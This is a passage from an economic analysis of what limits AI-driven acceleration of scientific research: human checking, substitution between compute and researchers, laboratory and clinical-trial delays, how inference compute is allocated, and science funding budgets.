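A public list of AI research tasks, with hours and success rates, would settle much of this. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. Its title refers to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Even less data is available for other sciences. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions by field and task, but these cover only the work that scientists bring to Claude. Estimating $\alpha$ also requires the hours they spend on everything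 else.

### Checking and peer review

Much of the remaining human work is checking what AI has produced. AI can write a paper in hours, but other scientists still have to decide whether it is right and whether it matters.

In October 2026, arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

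arXiv's moderators only screen papers, and full review takes far longer. If one referee spent four hours on each of October's papers, the work would occupy about 1,000 people full time. Two years earlier, half as many would have been enough. If the number of referees does not grow, each paper gets less attention or more papers go unreviewed.

The ceiling depends heavily on $\sigma$. Suppose checking takes 10% of research time and AI does everything else. The ceiling is $10L$ if every result needs the same amount of human checking, but $366L$ if $\sigma$ is 0.61. Reaching the higher figure would require extra AI work to replace most of the checking, perhaps by discarding weak results before anyone reads them. AI can probably do some of this filtering, but people would still have to catch the false results that get through. A model with a single $\sigma$ for all tasks probably overstates how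 easily other work can replace checking.

### Whether people can work around the scarce steps

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. The optimists' strongest argument is that people reorganise work to use less of whatever is scarce, and then automate the scarce steps too. On this view, the list of tasks humans do today is a poor guide to the limit on growth ten years from now.

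Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, however much the existing machines improved. Growth continued because companies kept automating more of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output. People also changed how they did the same task. Farmers tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors.

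Mathematicians are already moving part of refereeing from the model's human share to its automated share. With computer-checkable proofs, such as those released with many of OpenAI's October manuscripts, referees don't have to confirm each step themselves.

The human share also does not need to shrink quickly to support steady progress in science as a whole. If AI labour is plentiful, the number of human researchers is constant and $\sigma$ is 0.61, the ceiling rises 5% a year when the human share falls by about 2% a year, for example from 50% to 49%. With $\sigma$ at 0, the share has to fall by 5% a year. Both rates are much slower than the decline Anthropic measured in its own research. However, many sciences have steps that depend on equipment and physical experiments, which may be harder to automate.

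The timing is harder to predict. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to assume. Faster automation would raise the ceiling on output sooner, but would not remove it if people still had to do some tasks. If people always had to do 5% of tasks and $\sigma$ were 0.3, infinitely productive machines on the other 95% would raise output only 3.6-fold by Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

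Choosing research questions may be one of the last tasks AI takes over, since OpenAI's agents were still doing very little high-level planning in August 2026. Reorganising work can save scarce human time without helping researchers achieve more. For example, arXiv's cap on submissions saves its moderators time by turning away papers, including some that might have been worth reading.

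## Studies of equipment, experiments and waiting time

Even if AI did all the thinking in a research project, scientists would still need instruments, materials and time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 days of analysis and 60 days of laboratory work that cannot overlap. If AI makes the analysis $a$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{100}{60 + 40/a}$$

Tenfold faster analysis makes the project 1.56 times as fast, and instant analysis makes it 1.67 times as fast. After the tenfold speedup, more inference compute can save at most four more days.

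Any larger gain has to come from the 60 laboratory days. Scientists could replace some experiments with simulations, or buy more instruments and run experiments side by side. More instruments do not help with steps such as waiting for cells to grow. Suppose such waiting takes 20 of the 60 days:

| Change, with instant analysis | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1.67 |
| Twice as many instruments | 40 | 2.5 |
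| Unlimited instruments | 20 | 5 |
| Simulation replaces half of all laboratory time | 30 | 3.3 |
| Simulation and twice as many instruments | 20 | 5 |

These figures apply to a single project. A laboratory whose only microscope already runs day and night will not finish more projects when analysis becomes instant, unless its scientists choose better experiments. A laboratory with idle instruments could run several projects at once and finish more than 1.67 times as many.

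The limits differ greatly between fields:

| Field | What results wait for once analysis is instant |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking, and deciding which results matter |
| Computational biology | Compute for simulations, then laboratory tests of their predictions |
| Wet-lab biology | Instruments, materials and growing cells |
| Particle physics | A few very large machines that thousands of people share |
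| Drug trials | Patients, and time for the disease to develop |

Particle physics has some of the longest waits. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008. Unlimited AI labour in 1994 might have improved the design, but people would still have had to build the magnets and install them underground.

Computational work needs equipment too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing one new model design on The Well, a benchmark for scientific machine learning, takes about 960 H100-hours. At *TasteVal*'s rate of $2.50 per H100-hour, the test costs $2,400, as much as 20 hours of work by one of *TasteVal*'s human experts.

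### Can researchers replace experimental compute?

In AI research, the main equipment is experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and the rest on researchers, or $2 on compute for every $1 on researchers, with a range from about $1.40 to $3. Comparable figures for other sciences are harder to compile because instruments, buildings and running costs often come from different budgets.

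Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers and experimental compute can replace each other. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from the way companies responded to prices. A company that divides its budget sensibly should follow

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is experimental compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, the company should use $2^{\sigma}$ times as much compute per person.

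The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per person rose by even more. This gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means compute and labor replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. The number of such experiments a company can run is proportional to its experimental compute divided by its training compute, $T$. The equation becomes

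$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

This version gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The two versions give different answers because they measure the price of equipment differently. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, while the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Under the first version, this looks like a switch to the cheaper input, and under the second, it looks like paying more for something they could not do without.

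The table shows how much this matters when experimental compute is fixed. It gives both inputs equal weight, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does:

| $\sigma$ | Basis | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
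| 0.71 | US manufacturing | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's guess | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | High end of Forethought's guess | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's first estimate | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Unless $\sigma$ is close to zero, the first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies effort by roughly 2.4 to 4.6. The larger disagreement is about what happens after that. Whitfill and Wu show that when $\sigma$ is below 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which they consider fairly implausible.

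### Why the estimates do not settle it

The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changed, so they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

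Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio of 9 to 1, based on an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change $\sigma$, but a shift in the ratio over the decade would, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio shifted.

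The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork. Both prices and company size also moved steadily in one direction, so it is difficult to tell a response to prices from ordinary growth. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the first version, but it does not establish the second. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

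Ho and Whitfill use a middle case, with $\sigma$ equal to 1. Since compute takes two thirds of the budget, they give researchers a weight of one third. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies effort by only $2^{1/3}$, a 26% increase. The returns to adding researchers alone are therefore a third of the returns to adding both researchers and compute. This brings all of their estimates of the returns below 1, the level needed for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

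An experiment would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper alternative of surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from a fixed budget of experiments

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that better researchers can get much more out of the same chips by testing ideas on smaller models, designing experiments more carefully and stopping failing ones early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments even when their compute does not grow.

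One objection is that small experiments may not show what works in large models. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a good argument against a $\sigma$ of zero. However, the number of researchers grew over the same period, and they may have been getting better at extrapolating from small models, which might not continue.

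Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. In the manufacturing data, the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates from the wider economy imply that unlimited labour would make AI software progress 2 to 100 times as fast. Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible, a judgement based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute to be a bottleneck, and that report puts the possible speed-up between 2-fold and 20-fold.

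*TasteVal* provides direct evidence that AI can get more out of a fixed compute budget, since the best model tested matched the experts' results with less than half the compute. But the saving was in time on one chip, and using twice as many chips for half as long would not be equivalent, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier results.

The models' final scores have risen much more slowly than their compute multipliers. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The testers had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, so the lack of novelty may partly reflect the tasks.

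Agents do worse when they have to turn an open question into a study. R&D World describes a test in which two agents each wrote a paper on the central question of an unpublished conference submission. The original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them, citing weak experimental design among other faults. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers could compare them with their own answers. Still, experiments designed this poorly would waste experimental compute.

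Training also causes delays. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that each new generation of models could take months to train. Adding researchers does not shorten a run already under way. Developers could train for less time as algorithms improve, or upgrade existing models without retraining them from scratch, but either way they would give up some of the gain from a full training run.

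### AI designs that wait for laboratory tests

Biology has gained more slowly from AI than mathematics or physics because it depends on laboratory work, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). In protein design, the wait arises at laboratory testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 models used reasoning and code to design proteins, including small ones each meant to attach to one of five targets. Laboratory tests then found binding for all five.

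The details come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The protein company Onava carried out the tests:

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins | 322 | 35 (10.9%) | 9.2 |
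| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) | 1.4 |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) | 1.5 |

With more chips, GPT-6.2 could produce a thousand times as many designs, but at the same hit rate the laboratory would still need about nine tests for each new protein that binds. Better designs would reduce that number. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% hit rate, or about five tests per success, although the comparison is loose because the targets may differ in difficulty. The redesigned antibodies needed far fewer tests, probably because they started from proteins that already bound their targets.

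Computer tests can replace laboratory tests only when they predict the laboratory results well. On MotifBench, which scores protein designs by computer, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model passed, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. No laboratory has yet confirmed that advantage. OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warned that such scores are often of limited value because it is unclear whether they carry over to real use.

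### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory uses robots to run experiments and software to choose the next ones. It removes much of the human handling time and can work at night, but it does not speed up the chemical reactions. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe a system that made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, under different conditions in 96 small wells. The experiment had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C.

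If heating is the slowest step, one incubator can handle at most three batches a day, or 288 wells. A second incubator would double that. But if each batch depends on the results of the last, ten rounds take at least 80 hours, no matter how many incubators the laboratory has or how quickly an AI reads the results.

Most of these laboratories can do only a narrow range of work. According to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's new platform can investigate thousands of material variants, but these are for thin-film solar cells and other devices that use light. Bai and colleagues note that adding a new capability usually takes specialist engineers, and their system also tries to automate this step. AI agents write the controls and practise the robots' movements in simulation, then correct them in physical trials that people have approved. Bai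 and colleagues have not yet tested whether reusing these skills reduces the engineering work in other laboratories.

Alán Aspuru-Guzik, one of the system's developers, said in a 2023 interview that "you have to spend years building a self-driving lab" (quoted by Ball (2026) in *Must Go Faster*). Once the lab is running, people still have to fix faults, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. AI labour can therefore greatly raise experimental throughput where a suitable automated laboratory already exists, but the increase comes much more slowly where engineers have to build one first.

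### Delays in drug development

A protein that binds its target is only an early step toward a drug. Developers then have to test whether it is safe and helps patients, and some of those tests take years because the disease takes years to progress.

More patients can sometimes replace waiting. Suppose a trial needs 300 heart attacks to show whether a drug prevents them, and patients have them at a rate of 10% a year. The time $t$ that a trial with $n$ patients needs follows from

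$$n\,(1-e^{-0.1t}) = 300$$

The trial takes about 3.6 years after enrolment with 1,000 patients and just over one year with 3,000. But the larger trial needs more clinics and staff, and it cannot reveal side effects that appear only after three years. A trial of five-year survival needs five years of follow-up however many patients it enrols.

Regulation adds a delay that governments can change. The US Food and Drug Administration normally aims to decide on a new drug about a year after the company applies, or about eight months for priority drugs. In 2025 it introduced vouchers intended to cut this to one or two months for selected drugs. If a drug spends one year in design, seven in testing and one in review, making design and review instant would make development only 1.29 times as fast. AI could save more by predicting which candidates will fail, so that developers run fewer unsuccessful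 trials.

### How fast equipment can grow

AI companies have expanded their equipment very quickly. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold per year after the release of ChatGPT, while its staff grew about 2.3-fold. Public laboratories cannot expand nearly that fast, since most instruments need funding, space and trained technicians.

Suppose a laboratory's stock of instruments grows 5% a year. Instant analysis would immediately cut the 100-day project to 60 days of laboratory work. If all that work can be divided between instruments, another year's growth in their number would cut it only to about 57 days.

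Once analysis is plentiful, research effort in such a field grows only as fast as its capacity for experiments. If research productivity fell by 5% a year, that capacity would have to grow by 5% a year to keep progress steady. If it grew by only 2%, progress would at first slow by about 3% a year, however many AI researchers were available. Capacity can grow through better instruments as well as more of them, so a fixed budget may buy more measurements each year. AI could contribute most in these fields by designing cheaper instruments and finding simulations accurate enough to replace some experiments.

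## Allocation records: how much inference compute goes to science

Nobody has published a measurement of how much inference compute scientists use. A rough calculation from token counts and the number of researchers suggests that scientists account for about 1% of commercial use, but the share could be anywhere from 0.02% to 14%. Scientists also have to compete for chips with AI companies' own research and with business customers who can pay more.

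### Who uses the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. Suppliers had sold about 20 million, but data centres had yet to install the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much the five developers with the most compute could use:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
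|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 4% |

The five together had about 38%. OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. Google and Meta do not say how much of their compute goes to their AI laboratories, so Epoch AI had to guess the split.

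The other 62% runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, image generators, and AI for biology and robotics, among other things. So some scientific use happens outside the five companies, for example when a laboratory rents chips to run a protein-design program.

That remainder may soon shrink as a share of the total. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world as a whole, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Everyone else's compute could still grow in absolute terms.

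### How companies divide their compute

Company accounts usually separate research and development (R&D) from serving customers. Epoch AI has collected figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which can be set beside its estimates for OpenAI:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Share for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
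| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's even split in 2025 is close to the 44% inference share that Epoch AI used in its count of digital workers. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, so they are less certain than those of the Chinese companies, which had to publish accounts before selling shares.

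Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since grown to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI. These totals do not separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, but revenue gives some indication of the split. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the compute and infrastructure expense.

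In 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic 60% of its revenue. At that rate, it would have cost 103% of the third quarter's compute bill, so that percentage must have fallen. If it fell to 30% of revenue, serving customers took up 52% of the compute bill. That share would have stayed at 40% only if serving had fallen to 23% of revenue. Anthropic has therefore probably shifted compute toward serving customers, as OpenAI did a year earlier.

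Most R&D compute does not go into training the models that companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, then estimated what training those models had cost. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or 12.2% at MiniMax if its video models are excluded. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

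The rest of the money pays for experiments, models that are never released, and synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Writing synthetic data and running coding agents for a company's own researchers are both inference, but they count as R&D. A forecaster who counts only the chips that serve customers therefore misses the chips that run AI companies' research agents.

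### What OpenAI's own agents use

Cunningham and colleagues quote a figure from July 2026 that internal coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months, so the share started at 1% or less. It doubled every 27 days on average, close to the monthly doubling Emberson found in researchers' spending on agents.

OpenAI's October figures allow a rough guess at the size of the share. If the company has 2,000 researchers and each researcher's agents use an average of $5,000 of inference per workday at customer prices, the total over 250 workdays is $2.5 billion. The assumed average is higher than the reported median of $2,400 because the heaviest users, whom Udinmwen describes, pull it up. If half of the customer price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, the agents cost OpenAI $1.25 billion.

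OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to R&D, its research agents account for about 5% of R&D compute spending. OpenAI could then run many more research agents without buying more chips, by cutting back on experiments and training. It could also divert chips from customers, including scientists, but it would lose the revenue from them.

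### Estimating science's share

Anthropic sorts samples of Claude conversations by the occupation they resemble. In August 2025, about 7% fell under the life, physical and social sciences. This share is a poor measure of compute, because one long agent session can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. Some of those conversations were probably coursework rather than research.

Another estimate starts from the world's roughly ten million researchers. It assumes that a quarter of them use a language model on a given day, because between 17% and 25% of recent preprints in biology and mathematics acknowledge using AI. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output.

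| How those 2.5 million scientists use AI | Tokens per scientist per day | Science's share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chat messages of 4,000 tokens | 40,000 | 0.02% |
| One in ten works like Meta's staff, the rest only chat | 2.4 million on average | 1.4% |
| All work like Meta's staff | 24 million | 14% |

The Meta figure comes from a report that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Few university scientists are likely to use AI that heavily, and many probably do more than chat, so the middle row seems most plausible. Science's share of compute could be higher than its share of tokens if scientists choose larger models than other users do.

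If scientists provided 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, they would be buying less AI from the two companies than OpenAI's own researchers use. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the companies' combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, so scientists' share would be about $1 billion a year. By the estimate above, OpenAI's researchers use $2.5 billion worth at the same prices.

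### Demand growing faster than supply

In a May 2026 study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI found that tokens processed by Google, and Exponential View's total for all providers, were each growing about tenfold a year. The capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity was rising by a factor of about 2.9 a year.

Recorded use was still far below capacity, however. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could read and write 65 to 180 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. The 5 billion tokens in Exponential View's estimate are only 3% to 8% of that. Two corrections bring the limit much closer:

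| Assumption | Use as a share of capacity | Time until demand reaches capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens come from a model like Kimi K2.6 | 3% to 8% | 2.4 to 3.3 years |
| Models cost four times as much to run | 11% to 31% | 1.1 to 2.0 years |
| They do, and half the chips are busy with R&D | 22% to 62% | 5 to 17 months |

The fourfold cost roughly matches the cost gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 implied by Epoch AI's guesses about profit margins. Other factors work in the opposite direction. Much of Google's traffic probably comes from small models that summarise search results, and the table leaves out the capacity of older chips and Google's own chips. If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as it recently did for agents, the ratio of demand to capacity rises only 2.2-fold.

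Epoch AI's main reason to expect a shortage is software engineers' potential demand for tokens. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at one of these rates, engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could produce only 500 million a second with the longest requests Epoch AI considered. Research agents also work with long texts, so a shortage would affect them sooner than people who ask short questions.

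### What a shortage would do to scientists

By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, and some later deals cost far more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. If these are GB200s, that is 3.5 times the $3.30 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year rentals in August 2025, though the contracts may differ in length and in what they include. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

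Token prices had not followed by early September, when one index stood at less than half its June level. But an average price can fall during a shortage if many users switch to cheaper models, and Epoch AI expects them to. It also expects the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for work that justifies the price, such as coding.

A university laboratory with a fixed budget would get 23% fewer tokens if prices rose 30%. Companies could better afford to keep buying because each hour of work an agent saves is worth more to them. An hour of work costs about $48 for a postdoc and $225 for an AI company researcher, so the company can pay up to 4.7 times as much to save one. At customer prices, the inference that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day already costs more than six times as much as a postdoc's day of work. The university's result might be worth more to society,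 but that would not increase its budget.

Large customers may also find it easier to get guaranteed capacity. About 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they provided 74% of its revenue. Most laboratories are probably among the roughly 40 million smaller customers.

Rationing by quota would hurt science less than rationing by price. Anthropic's quotas were tightest at peak hours, and scientists can often run analyses overnight. Switching to smaller models would do little harm to routine work such as cleaning data, but it could prevent scientists from solving problems that only the best models can solve.

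### Compute reserved for public research

Governments can shield scientists from these prices by giving them time on public computers. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and offers researchers computing time from government agencies and companies. The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a machine with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. JUPITER, in Germany, was the European Union's largest AI machine for research in 2025 and has about 24,000 of the same chips.

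A GH200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so Isambard-AI and JUPITER together equal about 0.2% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI's R&D alone used about 30 times as much compute as the two machines provide. But the machines roughly match science's estimated share of commercial inference, which would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents if half of the five leading developers' chips served users and 1% of those chips were used for science.

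Public computing capacity is growing, but so is the world total. The Department of Energy has announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. That would have been 1.6% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, but if the world total grows 2.5-fold before the machine starts running, Solstice's share will be 0.6%.

Scientists also use these machines for simulations and training their own models, so only part of the capacity can run AI researchers. Unless a company agrees to install its closed models there, the AI researchers have to be open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks.

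## Budget data: how much AI research labour science funders can buy

Science funders could buy an enormous amount of AI research labour if AI cost as little in daily research as it does on benchmarks, but very little at the cost implied by OpenAI's staff survey. Public research budgets are growing slowly or shrinking, so nearly all growth in the labour funders can buy would have to come from falling AI costs.

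### What the world spends on research

World spending on research and development (R&D) may have reached $3.8 trillion in 2024, according to the OECD (2026). This total is adjusted for differences in local prices, and on that basis the United States and China each spent about $1 trillion. Market exchange rates better indicate how many tokens a country can afford, and at those rates China spent about half as much as the United States.

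The UN's intellectual property agency reports that world R&D spending more than tripled in real terms between 2000 and 2024, or grew at least 4.7% a year on average (WIPO, 2025). That is close to the 5% annual growth in research effort that steady progress requires. But effort grew more slowly than spending if researchers' wages rose faster than other prices. Spending in OECD countries also grew only 2.6% in 2024.

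The United States spent $937 billion on research and development in 2023 and an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a report from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. The US shares below come from NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*, and the Chinese shares come from *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026).

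| Who does the research | United States, 2023 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 78% | 77% |
| Government laboratories | 8% | 12% |
| Universities | 11% | 9% |

US universities do 46% of the country's basic research (research not aimed at a particular product), and they depend heavily on public money. The federal government pays for 55% of the $66.8 billion they spend on life sciences, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending*.

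The world spends around $380,000 on R&D for each of its roughly ten million researchers, so pay is only part of the cost. US universities usually spend a little under half of their research money on pay and benefits. A university would have to cut its research payroll by more than a fifth to free 10% of its research budget for AI from payroll alone.

Government R&D budgets in OECD countries fell 4.1% after inflation in 2024. Among the nine countries that had reported 2025 figures by March 2026, they fell by more than 5%, and the US budget fell 7.9%.

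Congress has treated the two main US funders of university science differently. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a 2026 budget of $47.2 billion, according to Kuo (2026) in *House Appropriators Continue Work on Two Minibuses for Fiscal Year 2026*. That is $415 million, or 0.9%, more than in 2025, although the administration had proposed a 40% cut. After inflation, the budget is still over 10% below its 2003 peak, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. For 2027, a House committee approved another $100 million, according to the advocacy group ACT for NIH (2026).

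The same committee approved $7 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields. O'Toole, in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*, reports that this is 20% less than the 2026 budget, which was therefore about $8.75 billion. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, describes twenty years of flat funding before that.

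### What one grant can buy

The table shows the annual cost if a university scientist used as much inference as OpenAI's researchers did in 2026, assuming 220 working days a year. The median researcher used $600 a day in August and $2,400 a day in October, while researchers in the heaviest-using tenth used $7,000 a day in August. Grants vary widely, but an ordinary NIH project grant pays roughly $600,000 a year including overheads, and an ordinary NSF award roughly $250,000. A postdoc costs about $96,000 a year, including benefits and overheads.

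| AI use per day | Cost per year | Share of a $600,000 grant | Share of a $250,000 grant | Postdocs for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $132,000 | 22% | 53% | 1.4 |
| $2,400 | $528,000 | 88% | 211% | 5.5 |
| $7,000 | $1.54 million | 257% | 616% | 16 |

Whether $132,000 is worth spending depends on which estimate of AI's usefulness is right. At the benchmark cost of $3.60 per hour of human work, it would buy the work of 18 full-time researchers. At the $450 an hour ($3,600 a day) implied by OpenAI's survey, it would buy the work of about 0.15 of a researcher, so the laboratory would do better to hire a postdoc. A scientist who spends only a few dollars a day on the most useful tasks probably gets much better value.

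GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Switching to Kimi K2.6 would cut a yearly bill of $132,000 to $17,600, and one of $1.54 million to about $205,000. The saving would be smaller if the weaker model needed more attempts, and there would be no saving on tasks it cannot do.

Subscriptions cost even less. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 discounted seats for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which have five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. Almost any grant could cover $180 a year for a premium seat, but a seat with a usage limit is unlikely to supply close to $600 of inference a day.

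### What a whole funder can buy

Suppose a funder with budget $B$ spends a share $s$ of it on inference, and AI costs $c$ for each hour of human work it replaces. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the number of researcher-equivalents is

$$N = \frac{s \times B}{2000 \times c}$$

If $s$ is 10%, NIH has $4.72 billion to spend on inference and NSF has $875 million:

| AI cost per hour of human work | NIH | NSF | All world R&D |
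|---|---|---|---|
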